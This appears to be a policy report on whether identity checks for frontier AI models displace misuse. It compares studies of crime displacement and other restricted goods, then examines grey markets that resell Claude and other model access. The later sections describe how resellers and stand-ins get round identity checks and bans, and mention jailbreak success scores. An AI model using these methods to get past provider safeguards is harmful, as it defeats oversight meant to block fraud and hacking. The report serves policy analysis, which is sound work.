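Suppose a burglar values a night on his usual street at $200, after allowing for effort and the chance of arrest. New alarms make the street useless to him, so he moves to his next-best option, a neighbourhood he barely knows, where a night is worth $60. He may go out less often. A second burglar values a night on the original street at only $80. The unfamiliar neighbourhood is worth minus $20 to him because he would have to take stolen goods home by bus, so he stops burgling.

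An offender whose crime is blocked moves to another only if he prefers it to not offending. The second crime is normally worth less to him than the first, or he would have been committing it already. Blocking the first therefore makes some offenders stop and leaves others to gain less. The exception is an offender who finds a better option only because the block made him look for one.

How many offenders stop when a crime is blocked depends on how much their second choice differs from their first. That difference reflects what Cornish and Clarke call choice-structuring properties, such as the skill a crime takes or the money it brings in. After a street-corner marijuana market was closed in Newport News, Virginia, observers saw none of its dealers at the other drug market where people claimed the trade had moved. That market was much smaller and sold heroin, which was a different business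 for the marijuana dealers, even though it looked like the obvious alternative to outsiders.

Offenders also differ in how committed they are to a crime. After street closures and intensive policing at a prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women working there had moved to other areas. Many had taken up the work because it was an easy way to make money, and they gave it up when it became harder. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing points out that even committed offenders need time to scout a new area or learn a new method, and they commit fewer crimes in the meantime.

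The case on the Center's list that most resembles an AI company's passport request comes from Sweden, where new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud. Researchers looked at a range of other crimes and found no evidence that the fraudsters had switched to them. It probably helped that fraudsters who could no longer pass cheques under false names had no other kind of cheque to use.

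By this argument, displacement is small when the second choice is much worse than the first, but it can be larger when the two are close. In an experiment in India that Blattman and colleagues cite, police set up checkpoints to catch drunk drivers, and the drivers took other routes, which got them home almost as well. They also cite research from Mexico, where drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased. Applying the displacement literature to AI requires deciding whether a second model is more like the heroin market or the other road.

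### Limits of the place-based evidence

It is reasonable to look for displaced crime near where it used to happen, because offenders prefer places they know, but this misses anyone who drives across town. After the bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that car theft fell sharply in the protected blocks. Their study became one of the best-known demonstrations that police deter crime, but they acknowledged that they could not rule out displacement they had not observed. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) adds that the redeployment may have changed policing across the rest of the city, so even distant blocks are an imperfect comparison.

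In Zhong's reanalysis, homicides and sexual assaults in Bogotá seemed to increase more than 250 metres from the patrolled streets but not close to them, which hints that some crime moved farther away. The pattern is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, so it may be chance. A study that looks for displaced crime only within one or two blocks of the patrolled streets would miss such a pattern even if it were real.

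Some displacement goes unseen however large an area researchers study. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that offenders may switch to crimes that victims seldom report or police seldom detect, such as shoplifting and internet fraud. It accepts that the published figures may therefore understate displacement. In the Bogotá survey, only about 27% of victims said they had reported the crime to the police. If a burglar in one of these studies had switched to online scams, the researchers would probably have counted the change as crime prevented.

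The hardest limitation to overcome is that the offenders in these studies had ties to a place. Offenders in Jersey City stayed near their homes and customers and avoided rivals' territory, but those reasons don't keep a romance scammer on one chatbot. He may have other reasons to stay, such as prompts he has refined for one model, but these are much weaker than ties to a neighbourhood.

The 26% figure is therefore a poor forecast for AI, and is likely too low for purposes that many models serve equally well. Diffusion of benefits may also be rarer, since in Jersey City it seems to have depended partly on offenders not knowing where the crackdown ended. Evidence from online services and controlled goods is closer to the scammer's situation, because people refused by one supplier can often try another without leaving home.

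## What happened when other goods and services were restricted?

Restrictions on pornography sites, cold medicine, hired cyberattacks and airline passengers all clearly reduced whatever they blocked. The wider activity usually fell much less, or recovered within weeks, because people disguised their location, found another supplier or did something else instead. By contrast, South Korea's rule that people register their real names before commenting on large websites hardly changed what commenters did.

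All five cases resemble AI access more than street policing does. Three involve showing identification, and in most of them people could reach an alternative without leaving home.

### Age checks on pornography sites

Since January 2023, 25 US states have required pornography sites to verify that their visitors are adults, with a government ID or something comparable. The laws make a good natural experiment because the states acted at different times and the sites responded differently. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked visitors from nearly every state that passed a law. XVideos, a close competitor run from the Czech Republic, ignored the laws.

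*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many Google searches people in each state with an age-verification law would have made without it, based on trends in states that had no such law. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% below that estimate, while searches for XVideos were 48.1% above it and searches for VPNs, services that make a user appear to be somewhere else, were 23.6% above it. Pornhub had started with about three times as many searches as XVideos, so XVideos's gain made up for only about a third of Pornhub's loss. By these figures, the laws look fairly effective.

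But a VPN also hides its user's location from this kind of study. Google uses internet addresses to work out where searches come from, so a Texan who connects through a server in California counts as a Californian and seems to have stopped using Pornhub even if he still does.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided this problem by following devices instead of searches. They had browsing records from about 550,000 phones and computers whose users had installed tracking software, so they knew which state a device belonged to even when its user turned on a VPN. They compared changes in browsing in states where Pornhub had just closed with changes over the same weeks in states where it was still open. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours people had been spending on the 25 most popular sites.

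| What happened | Hours out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that ignored the law | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites, probably through a VPN | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

Of every 100 hours of original viewing, the laws affected about 50. Of those, 40 continued in some form and 10 stopped, whereas studies of street crime have usually found that less crime moves than disappears. Most of the continued viewing was tactical displacement, meaning that people used a new method to reach the same site.

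Pornhub could hardly have learned this from its own records, which would have shown only that visitors from Texas disappeared and some extra visitors came from elsewhere.

The effects levelled off after about a week and stayed stable through the eight weeks that Brown and colleagues studied. Viewers aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. The researchers could not observe VPN use directly, so they inferred their figure for it from the time that people in restricted states kept spending on blocked sites. Their panel included only adults, mostly on desktop computers, and the software missed private browsing windows.

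These results may exaggerate what an identity check would do. In most states Pornhub shut out everybody instead of checking identities, so even adults willing to show a driving licence lost access. A check would leave those adults a legal way in, so it should push fewer of them towards a VPN.

Louisiana offers a partial test of this, because Pornhub stayed open there and verified ages through a system that showed it only whether a visitor was over 18. Lang and colleagues found that searches for VPNs jumped in Louisiana and then quickly faded, as one would expect if people needed them less. Yet searches for Pornhub fell by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale, close to the 34-point average across all the states with laws. Many people seem to have avoided a site that required proof of age about as readily as one that had closed. This is only one state, and people can visit a site without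 searching for it, but it suggests that even a fairly anonymous check drives away a lot of legitimate users.

Britain introduced a national age-check requirement on 25 July 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services between July and December (*Report on the use of age assurance*, 2026). All ten of the most popular pornography sites now have checks. Visits to pornography sites fell by a third within three months, according to PC Pro's *The VPN hunt is on* (2026). Pornhub had 9.8 million British visitors in August 2025, 1.5 million (13%) fewer than a year earlier, according to Briefly's *UK porn traffic down since beginning of age checks*, a summary of a Guardian story. The two declines can differ because someone who visits half as often still counts as one visitor.

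VPN use in Britain surged and then partly subsided, much as it had in Louisiana. Jain reports Ofcom's figures in *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage*. There were about 650,000 daily users before the rule, 1.5 million in mid-August and 900,000 in November, so about 70% of the increase had disappeared within four months of the rule's start. Some of the people who stopped using VPNs may have verified their age, and others may have found a site without checks or lost interest. The British figures have no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the American ones.

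Ofcom also tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 and found that 8% of those online had visited a pornography site. Half of these children reached only sites with checks, and 87% of the visits lasted less than 30 seconds. But one child accounted for so much of the time spent on these sites, more than half, that Ofcom removed that child's data from the averages. A check can turn away most of the people who try a service and still barely reduce total use if a few persistent people account for most of it.

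Britain's age checks still do not cover every pornography site. Ofcom found that some sites without checks had become more popular, and that almost half of the pornography services children visited had no checks. Enforcement can narrow this gap. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined one provider £700,000 for having no age checks, and its site has now introduced them. Later that month, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Pornhub's owner was meeting its duties.

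### South Korea's real-name rule

In the American states, people could avoid the check by going to XVideos. South Korea tried to cover every large website at once, requiring people from 2007 to register their real names before commenting. The aim was to reduce libel, false rumours and abuse after several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). The rule covered around 150 sites in 2007, according to the think tank KEI. It first applied to sites with more than 300,000 visitors, and the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 a year later (Poynter, 2012).

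The rule hardly reduced abuse. Poynter cites a study by the regulator, the Korean Communications Commission, which found that malicious comments fell by 0.9%. This national average may hide larger changes on particular sites. It also can't show whether people took their insults to small or foreign sites, although abuse on the large sites changed so little that not much of it probably moved.

The most likely explanation is that abusive commenters didn't need to move elsewhere because they could register truthfully and keep posting. Most presumably didn't expect anyone to pursue them. This failure is different from displacement, and counting people who moved would miss it. Of the five cases, the Korean rule is the closest to a pure identity check, since it didn't limit what a verified person could do next.

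The rule apparently deterred dissenters rather than the abusive posters it was aimed at. When the Constitutional Court struck it down in August 2012, all eight judges agreed that it discouraged people from voicing dissent for fear of punishment. Someone who criticises the government has more reason to worry about having their name on file than someone who insults a singer.

Registration also put personal data at risk, which the government had not planned for. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of a reported 35 million people, in a country of about 50 million, from SK Communications, which ran two of South Korea's most popular sites. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* argues that the real-name law made the breach worse, and links the breach to the government's decision soon afterwards to drop the requirement. A narrower version, for comments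 about candidates and parties during election campaigns, lasted until the Constitutional Court of Korea ruled against it too, in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021).

### Showing identification for cold medicine

Millions of people take the decongestant pseudoephedrine for colds, but small American laboratories also used it to make methamphetamine. A pharmacist can't tell which use a customer has in mind, just as an AI company can't tell why someone wants help with a piece of code, so legislators restricted its sale. Many states acted first, and a federal law that took effect in 2006 set a national minimum. Shops must keep the medicine behind the counter, ask for identification, record each sale and sell each customer no more than 3.6 grams a day, according to Pharmacy Times' *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 takes aim at drug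 crisis*.

*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compares states that introduced their rules on pharmacy sales at different dates. It estimates that the rules reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories operating in a state by 36%, but finds no evidence that people consumed less methamphetamine.

Imports are the obvious explanation. CHPA, the trade association for makers of over-the-counter medicines, cites a 2011 Justice Department assessment that 75% to 80% of the methamphetamine in the United States came from Mexico. Mexican producers did not buy their ingredients from American pharmacies, so the rules did not affect the largest source of supply. CHPA has an interest in this argument because it opposes stricter rules on its members' products, but the estimate is the government's.

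Even the fall in laboratories did not last. U.S. Pharmacist's *Pseudoephedrine stricter controls in the future* reports that police seized 1,605 laboratories in the first half of 2008, up from 1,475 in the first half of 2007. Between the last quarter of 2007 and the second quarter of 2008, the price of a gram of methamphetamine fell from $284 to $238, and purity rose by 12%. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, who studied a later Mississippi law that made pseudoephedrine prescription-only, reason that if such a rule makes methamphetamine scarcer, its price should rise. By that test, methamphetamine was getting easier to buy about two years after the federal law, although prices also depend on events in Mexico unrelated to pharmacies.

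The congressional watchdog GAO attributes the rebound in laboratories to changes in how people got pseudoephedrine and how they made methamphetamine from it. The main new way to get it was "smurfing", in which an organiser sends a group of people to several pharmacies, where each buys the legal amount. Each buyer could show a genuine ID and stay within the limit. The checks failed overall, even though they worked at each counter, because nobody was adding up the purchases of people working together.

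The rules may still have been worthwhile, because a home laboratory can burn down a house and poison the people living in it, and importing the drug does neither. If imports fully replaced the lost home production, addiction would have stayed the same while fires and contamination fell. This would be benign displacement in Barr and Pease's sense, but a study that measured only consumption would have shown no effect.

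### Police takedowns of hired cyberattacks

A DDoS attack floods a website or a home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. People who lack the skill to launch one can hire a service called a "booter" for as little as a few dollars a month. Teenagers have used booters to disrupt online school exams, and gamers use them to knock opponents offline. Like a chatbot that writes scam messages, a booter lets people cause harm they could not manage alone. Police have mostly tried to close these services. This is a blunter measure than checking their customers, but it raises the same question about where the customers go.

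In December 2018 the FBI seized the websites of 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary reduction in DDoS attacks. One of the services soon returned under a new web address. Using other data, researchers at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre found that attacks recovered after about six weeks and that a large surviving booter took over much of the business of those that had closed.

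Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, seizing 48 booters, about half of those operating. Researchers from Cambridge and elsewhere helped choose the targets. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes what followed. Police redirected the seized addresses to a page the researchers ran, which let the researchers count the people still trying to visit the sites. The researchers also used four separate sets of attack records, because each captures only some of the attacks.

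Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, usually under an almost identical name, and half of those did so within 19 hours. They struggled to attract customers, and their traffic was 80% to 90% lower than before the seizures. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% but returned to their earlier level within about six weeks.

Visits to the booters that police had targeted stayed far below their old level, but the number of attacks returned to normal. Judging a restriction by what happens to the supplier can therefore be misleading. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery to smaller booters that set up after the seizures, though some customers may have used other services or methods. The two biggest booters, which by their own count had carried out more than half of all attacks, survived throughout.

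Even the six-week fall may be partly seasonal. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and in two of the four datasets they also fell significantly the previous December, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound.

In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of which they had already seized the previous December. All 11 returned, and the seizures had no clear effect on the number of attacks. The operators had become faster at setting up new addresses. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only people weakly committed to the business, in which case the first round would have removed most of them.

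A far cheaper measure may have had a longer effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters and warned them that such attacks are illegal. Many users had wrongly believed that they were legal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds and seems to have stopped the growth of attacks on British targets for six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results, so the British success may have been partly luck, but a warning could plausibly work on people who had never thought of themselves as criminals.

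### Metal detectors at airports

On 5 January 1973, the United States began screening airline passengers with metal detectors, and hijackings fell sharply. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared four American policies against terrorism and found that the detectors were the most successful. An earlier study by William Landes found far fewer hijackings in the three years after screening began, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*.

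In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) tested whether new policies led terrorists to switch from one kind of attack to another. They used quarterly records of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical model that estimates how different kinds of attack rise and fall together. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats decreased, while kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers barricaded themselves in with hostages increased. According to the University of Alabama, Enders found that complex operations such as kidnappings replaced hijackings one for one.

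Later reviewers were less sure about the total. A systematic review summarised by CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to research on crime, pooled several estimates and found that tighter airport security was associated with about 6.8 more attacks other than hijackings per period studied. When the reviewers combined hijackings with all other attacks, they found no statistically significant change. That result is compatible with other attacks fully replacing the prevented hijackings, but also with a modest fall or rise in the total that the data were too noisy to reveal. Public Safety Canada, summarising a review of the same field, reports an almost complete absence of high-quality evaluations.

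A count of incidents is also a poor measure of harm. An assassination always kills someone, while everyone may survive a hijacking. If terrorists replaced each hijacking with one assassination, the detectors could have increased total harm while protecting airline passengers very well.

Hijackers had different aims. *Testing a rational choice model* separates hijackings related to terrorism from those with other motives, and finds that new attempts in general became less likely once airports had metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints. The detectors blocked both kinds of hijacker equally, but a group that wanted publicity or the release of prisoners could kidnap an ambassador instead, while a man who wanted to be flown to another country had no good alternative.

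The American authorities screened passengers at every commercial airport, so a hijacker could not drive to one without screening. This prevented the kind of displacement that undermined the age-verification laws, but it could not stop people who were willing to commit a different crime.

### Four features that affect displacement

The cases differ in how similar the available substitute was, how determined users were, how many suppliers there were, and whether the restriction covered all of them.

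| Case | How close was the substitute? | How determined were the users? | Were suppliers few? | Were all suppliers covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks in US states | Very close: a similar free site, or the same site through a VPN | Mostly casual, with some heavy users | A few large sites and a great many small ones | No: some of the largest sites ignored the laws |
| Korean real-name rule | Hardly needed, since people could register and carry on | Probably mixed | Around 150 large sites at first | Only large sites |
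| Pseudoephedrine | Very close for drug users: imported methamphetamine | High: addicted users and makers who earned money | Many pharmacies, plus foreign producers | All American pharmacies, but no foreign producers |
| Booter takedowns | Very close: another booter | Mostly casual, with a committed core | Dozens, and easy to start | About half in December 2022 |
| Metal detectors | Close for terrorist groups, poor for some other hijackers | High | Many airports under one set of rules | Yes, within the United States |

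Five cases are too few to show which feature matters most, especially as several features vary together, but it is probably how closely the alternative matches what was restricted. In each case where people kept up the activity, they had an alternative that served nearly the same purpose at little extra cost. Where the alternative was poor, as it was for a hijacker who wanted transport, there is less reason to expect that the harm continued.

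How determined people are affects both how many of them a restriction stops and how long it works. A warning was enough to stop people who thought booters were legal, but operators who had already been through one seizure came back within days of the next. Casual users tend to leave early, so a company that measures the effect of a check in its first month may mostly be measuring their departure.

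The number of suppliers matters mainly because it is easier to cover a few than many, but how quickly new ones can appear also matters. An operator who lost his booter needed only a new web address and a copy of his old code, so seizing half of the market had little lasting effect. The same would probably have been true if the market had contained only three booters.

Applying identity checks widely helps only if they stop the right people. South Korea required them on its large websites and American legislators required them at every pharmacy, but in both countries people with genuine identification kept doing what the rules were meant to prevent.

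Frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones at any given time, share some of these features. They have few suppliers, and a new one can't set up overnight because training such a model takes enormous amounts of computing power and money. This favours identity checks, and it sets frontier models apart from booters and pornography sites. But coverage is a weakness, because OpenAI and Anthropic check only some users and some capabilities, and nobody can check the users of an open-weight model once it is on their own computers. The American age-verification laws had a similar gap, with half of the viewing taking place on sites that never asked for proof of age.

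The other two features depend on the misuser. Some purposes have closer substitutes than others, and misusers range from teenagers curious about hacking to gangs that live off fraud. An average across all misusers would hide as much variation as Ofcom's average would have if it had included that one persistent child.

Under the American age-verification laws, three-quarters of the restricted viewing that continued went through VPNs, which worked because Pornhub was blocking users by location. That workaround does not carry over directly to identity checks on AI models. A scammer in Lagos can use a VPN to appear to be in London, but he still lacks a passport that matches his face. To keep using a model that requires one, he needs somebody else to pass the check for him.

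## Can misusers keep using the same models through other people's accounts?

Misusers can keep using the same models through other people's accounts, often for less than the official price. Resellers run a large trade in access to closed models, and it was still thriving in autumn 2026, months after Anthropic began asking some users for passports. Most customers appear to be programmers in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell, but a romance scammer can buy from the same resellers. The scammer may get a weaker model than he paid for, and the reseller can read everything he sends.

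### Suppliers, resellers and buyers

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a supply chain in which most people do only one or two jobs. Account merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, and other suppliers sell them the foreign phone numbers and payment services they need. Resellers, which Chinese developers call "transfer stations", pool these accounts and sell access to them. Some customers use the model themselves, some build it into their own products, and some resell access on Taobao, a Chinese e-commerce site. If an AI company shuts down one reseller, its suppliers and customers remain, so a replacement can start quickly.

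Much of this resale happens in the open. In one office building in Beijing's university district, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Matt Lenhard, who tracks resellers' websites, found in July 2026 that the ten busiest drew a combined 3.6 million visits a month, a figure quoted from his investigation in link blogger skybrian's *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*. The figure counts visits rather than people, and customers whose software connects directly to a reseller may rarely open its website.

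The English-language trade looks much smaller. In August 2026, Okta, a company that sells login software, published an investigation of services advertised on criminal forums and messaging apps. It found more than half a dozen, which it considers a fraction of the total. Two had accidentally exposed how many customers they had, and both had fewer than 1,000.

AI companies charge other businesses by the token, a fragment of text. Chinese resellers typically charge one yuan (about 14 cents) for tokens that cost a dollar from Anthropic, and Qian puts the usual discount at 70% to 90%. One service Okta examined charged 5% to 15% of the official price. Lenhard found a package offering $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $60), less than 2% of its face value.

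Resellers can charge so little partly because their own access costs them little. They collect free trial credits, exploit discounts for students and companies, and divide one $200 monthly subscription among several customers. Some use stolen payment cards. They may also sell the exchanges that pass through their servers, since long ones about real programming problems make good training data. Several Chinese developers said some resellers make their actual profit this way, but Qian could not verify how common it is.

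### The February 2026 campaigns

The largest documented use of such accounts predates Anthropic's passport requests by about two months. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

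According to Anthropic, the developers gained access through resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

Anthropic said it had high confidence in these attributions. It based them on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It also matched some of Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. The announcement describes this evidence but does not include it. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because it already supported American limits on chip exports and used the campaigns to argue for them.

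Qian thinks Anthropic and the White House, which made similar accusations in an April memo, misread the market. In her view, they present the resellers as a tool that a few AI developers built to copy American models, when professors, students and hobbyists use the same services. Her objection is compatible with most of what Anthropic reported. If one network mixed the developers' traffic with other people's, many of its 20,000 accounts were presumably serving those other people too, so the number is better evidence of how large a reseller can grow than of how much misuse there was.

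### What the customer receives

A reseller's customer can't see which model is answering. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested whether customers get the model they pay for. They searched the code published with papers from two AI conferences, followed the web addresses in it to other projects, and found 17 unofficial services that 187 academic papers had used. They chose three popular services, tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each, and put the same questions to the official versions.

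| Service | Average drop in accuracy, maths and science | Average drop in accuracy, medicine and law | Models that failed the identity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.81 points | 16.96 points | 5 of 8 |
| E | 2.64 points | 15.71 points | 2 of 8 |
| H | 6.46 points | 14.75 points | 4 of 8 |

Some results were much worse than the averages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical licensing exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. The largest gap was 47.21 percentage points. On competition maths problems, service A's versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner scored about 40 points below the official ones. Many other gaps were much smaller, and service E's GPT-5-mini slightly outscored OpenAI's own on a set of science questions.

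For the identity test, the researchers compared each model's answers to a set of probing questions with the answers of known models. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) failed. Two services that advertised GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model, and one of them charged OpenAI's full price for GPT-5. But four of the eleven matched a newer or larger model from the same company as the advertised one, so some of those customers may have received a better model than they ordered. The test seems reliable, since it was right 96% of the time when the researchers tried it on six connections whose models they knew.

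Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three services despite its very poor exam results. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers saved money by cutting how much it could reason before answering. They also found that a higher price did not predict better results, so customers can't avoid the problem by paying more.

The audit covered only three services, ran from September to December 2025 and included none of Anthropic's models. It can't show how often today's resellers swap models, though their incentive to do so hasn't changed.

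Some misusers who try to keep using the same model are therefore using a different one without knowing it. The scammer may believe he still has GPT-5 through a reseller when his letters are coming from an open-weight model. By this report's definitions, that is spatial displacement, although he intended tactical displacement.

The researchers also tried four known techniques for getting models to comply with harmful requests. The most successful one against Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google but about 0.67 through the resellers, so the resold version was less useful to an attacker as well. But with GPT-5-mini, one technique got slightly more harmful answers from one reseller than from OpenAI, although both scores were close to zero.

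### After the passport requests

When Anthropic introduced document checks in April 2026, Osawa's *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* predicted trouble for Chinese businesses that had been using Claude despite the ban. Six months later, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) cited a report that the resale market had expanded rapidly.

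This growth doesn't prove that resellers can pass the check. Anthropic asks only some users for documents, so many resold accounts may never have faced a request. Qian wrote in May that she could still use Claude from mainland China without being asked for documents. Some resellers also get Claude from cloud companies instead of Anthropic. One reseller told its customers that it used accounts with Amazon's free credits for new users, and Okta found signs that another had used Google's cloud.

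Some people, known here as stand-ins, are also reportedly paid to take the check so that somebody else can use the account. Qian writes that recruiters travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to find them, but her stated basis, in a footnote, is "informal conversations and desk research". The blogger aritang (2026), whose references include a Chinese technology outlet, says that the stand-ins earn a few dollars and that resellers then charge seven times the price for access. That markup is hard to reconcile with the steep discounts reported in nearly every other source.

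*Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) describes a viral post on RedNote, a Chinese social network, by a user who said he had ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorbike from Bali to Sumatra to offer villagers cash for verifying accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed that any such deal went through.

Advertisements are somewhat better evidence. Antipov reports that the Hong Kong outlet HK01 found accounts registered to Indonesians on sale for 350 to 2,400 yuan, roughly $50 to $340, depending on the subscription. The sellers offered no protection against later bans. An advertisement shows that someone expects to find buyers, but the account may not work or even exist. When Okta looked into a $40 account for an AI video service, it found that a criminal forum had banned the seller for cheating customers.

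Misusers could plausibly pay other people to pass identity checks for them, because a similar trade existed before. Sellers offered iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30 so that buyers could use Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that identifies people by their eyes. Some people are probably doing the same for AI accounts, but it is unknown how many do so or how often they succeed.

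Forged documents seem to be less popular. Chinese forum users complain about the quality of AI-generated forgeries and warn that the sites offering them may be collecting customers' photographs. Antipov reports that Persona, which runs Anthropic's checks, analysed more than 27 million selfies that companies in various industries had rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026. That count excludes fakes that got through, and the rejected selfies were not specifically from attempts to use AI models.

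Prices give a rough idea of the check's effect. In 2025, Qian's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* found a private Claude Pro account on Taobao for 199 yuan ($27) a month, when Anthropic charged $20. The cheapest account HK01 found in 2026 cost 350 yuan. The listings may not cover the same plan or period, but we would expect such an increase if private accounts had become harder to supply. Pooled access stayed very cheap.

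Identity checks should hurt resellers of free credit more than resellers of shared subscriptions. Suppose paying someone else to pass the check costs $30, as it did for an iris scan. A reseller who opened an account only to collect $5 of free credit would lose money. He could still profit from splitting a $200 subscription among ten customers, because the $30 would add only $3 to each customer's cost. He would have to pay it again whenever the company banned the account, so a check puts far more pressure on resellers if the company bans accounts quickly.

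Resellers can also look for accounts that nobody checks. Lenhard expects identity checks to push abuse towards companies that build products on AI models. Some resellers already route requests through poorly protected customer-support chatbots, leaving the chatbot's owner with the bill. Willison (2026), a software developer who read Lenhard's investigation, says the market has made him even more cautious about putting his own AI applications online. He also notes that the investigation relied mainly on one Chinese forum thread, so its account of resellers' methods may not represent the whole market.

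### Honest customers as cover

Regional bans seem to create most of the demand. Academics and engineers in China told WIRED that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code (*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*). The most popular Claude seller that Qian found on Taobao in 2025 had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Many reviewers were computing students, and some credited Claude with getting them through their courses. Of the 187 papers in the audit by Zhang and colleagues, 116 had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

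OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the Chinese financial company Ant gave its employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. A passport check would have covered only the people who opened the accounts.

These customers are breaking Anthropic's rules, but most want help with ordinary work. None of the investigations counts the buyers who want help with fraud or hacking, and those buyers have good reason to hide it. Even if they are a tiny share of the market, they could do serious harm.

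Resellers' honest customers, who are the majority, make misuse easier. Their money supports a mature business with price-comparison sites and, at some services, customer support, so a scammer doesn't have to organise access himself. Their traffic also hides his, because the AI company sees the reseller's account and internet address, and his requests arrive among thousands of others about code. If the company bans the account, the reseller moves all its customers to a new one, including the scammer. The company also can't infer much from the fact that someone uses a reseller, because so many customers just want to finish their homework.

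Because the model is closed and the developer still runs it, automatic filters can refuse or flag a harmful request whoever owns the account. Anthropic found the 2026 campaigns even though the reseller had mixed them with other traffic, because variations on the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times. A scammer writing to a few dozen victims would produce no such pattern. Resellers therefore weaken safeguards that depend on identifying a person, such as bans, much more than those that depend on the content of a request. OpenAI's new approval rule for gateways is meant to restore some of its ability to identify users, but an unapproved reseller has no reason to cooperate.

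### What a misuser gives up

Price will deter few misusers, since pooled access is cheaper than the official service. Model quality matters more to some than to others. A scammer may not notice a weaker substitute model, but someone using it to look for new flaws in a bank's software would be wasting their time.

A more serious drawback is that the reseller can read each prompt, and the scammer's prompts include his victims' names and his whole method. Qian reports that Chinese developers have warned of fraud and blackmail based on data leaked from resellers. A criminal can hardly report either to the police. On the other hand, many resellers accept cryptocurrency and ask for no personal information. The scammer can stay anonymous to the AI company, but he has to trust a stranger who is also breaking the company's rules.

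Some resellers attack their customers. Huxiu describes a study of 28 paid services and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code, 17 tried to steal cloud-account credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency. Most of the services did none of this. The danger is greatest for a hacker who lets an AI agent run commands on his own computer.

Resellers can also shut down suddenly. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they finished writing, and accounts at the others may stop working whenever an AI company bans them. This is less of a problem for a scammer, who can wait a day and find another seller, than for an intruder who loses the model halfway through breaking into a network.

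### Stolen accounts and verified misusers

A thief who takes over a verified account doesn't need a stand-in, because the owner has already passed the identity check. Huxiu reports that the accounts in resellers' pools come mainly from theft, leaks and discounted subscriptions. Qian is more cautious, saying it is hard to establish what share were bought with stolen or fraudulent cards. The seller of the $40 video account told Okta that a hacked account was more likely to be shut down than a newly created one. He had a reason to say so, because he was selling a new account, but he may have been right, since the owner of a hacked account can notice and complain.

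Identity checks make verified accounts more valuable to thieves. Okta recommends that AI companies require passkeys, which are login credentials that can be tied to a device. It says it hasn't seen passkeys used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells passkey support, and fraudsters may not have needed passkeys so far. Okta also acknowledges that passkeys won't stop a determined human from opening an account.

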